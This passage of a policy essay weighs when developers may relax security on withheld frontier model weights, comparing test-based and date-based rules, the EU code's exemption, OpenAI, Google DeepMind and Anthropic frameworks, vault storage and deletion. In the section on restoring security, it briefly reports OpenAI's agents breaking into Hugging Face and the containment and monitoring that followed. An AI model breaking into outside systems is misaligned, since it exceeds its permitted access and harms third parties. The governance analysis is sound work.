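The date and the test give the same result if the forecast is right, but the date is several times worse if the forecast is wrong. The test does better because the developer pays for the expensive security for longer, 28 months in the second row and all five years in the last two. Another drawback of a published date is that a patient thief knows how long to wait.

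In the last row, a developer that compared only general ability would see rivals catch up after seven months, relax its security and take the loss of 7.8. The test has to cover the ability that led the developer to withhold the model, and compare the model with what each kind of thief could otherwise use. For a state, that includes its laboratories' unreleased models, so the developer will often have to guess.

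*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the European Union's code on AI safety and security, requires companies that sign it to protect a model's weights throughout the model's life. They are exempt if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download.

The word "inferior" makes the exemption stricter, since an open model that only matches the withheld one doesn't trigger it. The exemption is looser in that it doesn't specify whether a model that is worse overall but better at one dangerous task qualifies. A cautious reading would deny the exemption to such a model. The exemption is also all or nothing, whereas the calculation suggests that a developer could often relax security a little well before it could safely remove it.

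Such a test would be hard to apply because two honest assessors could disagree about whether GLM-5.3 has matched Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits. The developer has a reason to side with the assessor whose answer would save it money, so someone else should make the final decision.

A date is still useful as a minimum. A developer could promise not to relax security before the end of the second year, and then only if the model passes the test. It would also need to say in advance what would make it tighten security again. OpenAI already does something similar under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the EU code and Californian law. When it accepts a model's remaining risk, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might no longer hold. For a withheld model, those conditions might include a new scaffold that revived a dangerous ability,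 or a treaty partner giving notice that it will leave the treaty.

### What the companies' own frameworks allow

The three leading American developers all have published safety frameworks that let them take rivals' models into account, though in different ways.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may lower its safeguards for such a capability if it rigorously confirms that another developer has built or released a model at one of those levels without comparable safeguards. It must judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. Models at the Critical level need extra security during development, even if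 OpenAI never releases them.

OpenAI may soon replace that version. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. In September, OpenAI still used the existing framework to judge Astra, its first model at the Critical level for hacking.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a level of security for each dangerous capability, based on RAND's levels:

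| Capability | Recommended security | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced groups | The people it would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it |
| Help with severe cyber attacks | The same | Automated defence and adaptation limit the damage |
| Substantially faster AI research | SL3 | A thief could progress to more powerful models |
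| Full automation of AI research | SL4 | A thief with enough chips could quickly go much further |

Google DeepMind may adjust these levels if a model is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. It can also accept a lower level if its protection is at least as strong as what other developers give similar models. Google DeepMind adds that its recommendations will have limited benefit to society unless the whole field follows them.

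One objection to the reasoning about weapons is that even if a terrorist group can't break into Google, it could get the weights after a more capable thief steals them and then publishes or loses them. The reasoning about cyber attacks is stronger, and it gets stronger still during a long hold if defenders use the time to repair software.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first group includes security controls and other protections for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. This division replaced the unconditional promise that Anthropic withdrew in February. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped and others went ahead, the developers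 with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Anthropic can therefore justify going ahead with a risky model partly by arguing that it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. If it does, it must publish an analysis of how its models and protections compare with competitors'. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also says it will acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total.

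Anthropic has committed to delay further development and deployment if it develops a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last as long as needed for Anthropic to have a strong argument that the risk is contained. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a unilateral pause on these terms would tend to end at about the time that stealing the model stopped giving a thief a head start.

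### Whether standards sink together

Critics object that clauses like these let every developer justify lower standards by pointing to another developer. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause soon after the company published it. OpenAI anticipated the problem, so it requires its own safeguards to remain better than the other developer's. This keeps two developers with the same rule from repeatedly lowering their safeguards below each other's, but a careful company could still drop to just above the level of the most careless one, which may have no framework at all. Google DeepMind's rule is even less strict, since matching other developers can be enough.

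Suppose two developers hold equally dangerous secret models, each with a 10% chance of being stolen in a given year. The chance that at least one is stolen is 19%. If one developer relaxes its security and its risk doubles to 20%, that chance rises by nine points, to 28%. If the other then does the same, the chance rises by another eight points, to 36%. The second developer can truthfully say that it added less risk than the first, but together they have nearly doubled the chance of a theft.

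A good argument also supports the clauses. If one of the two developers spent heavily to cut its own risk from 10% to 1%, the combined chance of theft would fall only to 11%, because thieves could still get the other model. And if an equally capable model were free to download, that spending would prevent almost no misuse.

A rival's model reduces the damage from a theft only if thieves can already get it, for example because its weights are published. A poorly secured secret model doesn't reduce the damage until somebody steals it. OpenAI's clause applies when another developer has built a dangerous model, even without releasing it, and Google DeepMind's applies when others protect similar models no better. For a long hold, both clauses would be safer if they counted only models that the thief in question can already use.

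Outsiders also have trouble checking how the companies apply their rules. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that the framework is a weak commitment because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the 2026 update, approves of the stronger security for models open to misuse but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. Anthropic requires approval by its board and trust, which is a better check, though both are still parts of Anthropic.

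For models that automate AI research, Anthropic's industry recommendations call for security roughly at SL4, aimed at the strongest attackers outside a credible safety regime. Developers inside the regime would not need to guard their weights against each other. That makes sense if the regime can detect cheating, but covert projects in member countries and governments planning to leave the agreement have some of the strongest reasons to steal weights. A developer should probably keep guarding against other members until inspectors have shown over several years that they can detect cheating.

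### Why relaxed security is hard to restore

A developer that relaxes security too early can't fully correct the mistake. Tightening it again doesn't recover stolen copies, and it may not remove an intruder who set up hidden access while security was weaker.

Rebuilding protection is also slow. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI halted research runs whose models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then had to review each kind of work separately. When OpenAI described the changes in August 2026, a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still paused and had not yet moved to the new standard. The company reported great cost and delays to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. These measures were mainly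 meant to contain AI models, but isolated networks and better security logs also help keep thieves out.

The delay matters most when a deal collapses. Suppose a developer has let its theft risk rise to 10% a year and needs eighteen months to restore the old protection. If the deal fails, there is a 14% chance that somebody steals the weights before the work is done. Finke's proposed notice period for leaving an agreement is four months, so most of the rebuilding would happen after the deal had ended. A theft then would also come just as everyone had started racing again.

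In a unilateral pause, the developer can relax security with little chance of regretting it once rivals have passed the withheld model in every dangerous ability, because there is no deal that could collapse. In a coordinated pause, it would be wiser to begin with cuts the developer can reverse in days, such as simpler approval for researchers who need the model. It could keep the isolated building and the vetted staff, even if the staff had little to do. Connecting the isolated network to the internet would be unwise, since an intruder may need only one opportunity to steal the model.

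### Research secrets

Research methods may still need protection after a developer relaxes it for old weights, because a thief can apply the methods to later models and researchers may have improved them during the pause.

If a model's old methods have leaked but nobody else has the chips to use them, the developer can relax protection for those methods but keep protecting the weights.

Companies tend to keep their old weights and new methods on the same networks. If a developer relaxed its network security because its old weights had lost their value, an intruder might get its new methods as well. The developer would have to separate the two before relaxing security.

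Unauthorized use is also a problem. An intruder who can't copy a model of several terabytes without setting off an alarm might instead run it on the developer's chips and take only the answers, such as a list of software flaws. Limits on outgoing data do little to stop this, because the answers are small. The developer has to monitor what everyone, including its own staff, asks the model for as long as it is running.

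### Keeping the weights offline

A developer can stop using a model if its weights are nearly impossible to protect from the best intelligence services while in daily use. It could encrypt the weights, store them on disconnected drives in a vault and split the key among, for example, five people, any three of whom could together decrypt them. A thief would then need physical access to the drives and the help of three insiders, and nobody could run the model without the keyholders' permission.

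Suppose the risk of theft is 0.2% a year while the model is in the vault and 10% a year while it is running. If the developer runs the model for one month each year, the average risk is about 1.0% a year (10% ÷ 12 + 0.2% × 11 ÷ 12). That is just within the tolerable risk for a five-year hold in which rivals have stopped completely, the hardest case in the first table. Both risks are guesses, and an attacker who knew the schedule could prepare all year for that month. Still, running the model for less time may cost less than making a running data centre ten times as hard to steal from.

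The main drawback of keeping the model in a vault is that people can't use it. For most of the year, partners couldn't use it to find and repair software flaws, and safety researchers couldn't study it. One month might be enough to retest it with the newest scaffolds. The developer of a hacking model would do better to let defenders use it for the first year or two and then lock it up. A model that could design pathogens has much less defensive use, so its developer could lock it up much sooner.

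### Deleting the weights

Deleting a model is the only way to eliminate the risk of future theft. Under the EU code, a company's duty to protect a model ends when it deletes the model or publishes the weights. Deletion works only if the developer finds every copy, including backups, compressed versions and the snapshots engineers save during training. A snapshot from near the end of training may be almost as good as the finished model.

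If rivals have overtaken a model and it has no special abilities, the developer loses little by deleting it, but a thief would also have gained little by stealing it. In a strict coordinated pause, the model keeps its value for both of them. If the risk of theft is 10% a year and rivals make no progress, keeping the model for five more years carries an expected loss of 39, which the developer has to weigh against everything it could do with the model afterwards.

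Deleting a withheld model would set back a covert project more than its developer, because the developer has more chips to train a replacement. In the earlier example, a model takes a lawful developer three months to train and a covert project thirty. If the developer deleted the weights but kept its chips, data and methods, it could build a similar model when the pause ended. The covert project would lose a shortcut it could hardly do without, while the developer would face a three-month delay and have to pay for another training run. The developer would also have to repeat its safety tests, because a second run wouldn't produce exactly the same model.

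The developer would then have to guard its methods and data more closely, since anyone who had them could rebuild the model. Governments would have a harder problem, because an inspector can watch a company wipe its drives but can't prove that no copy exists elsewhere. If one side deleted its best model and the other secretly kept its own, the honest side would start the next race at least three months behind.
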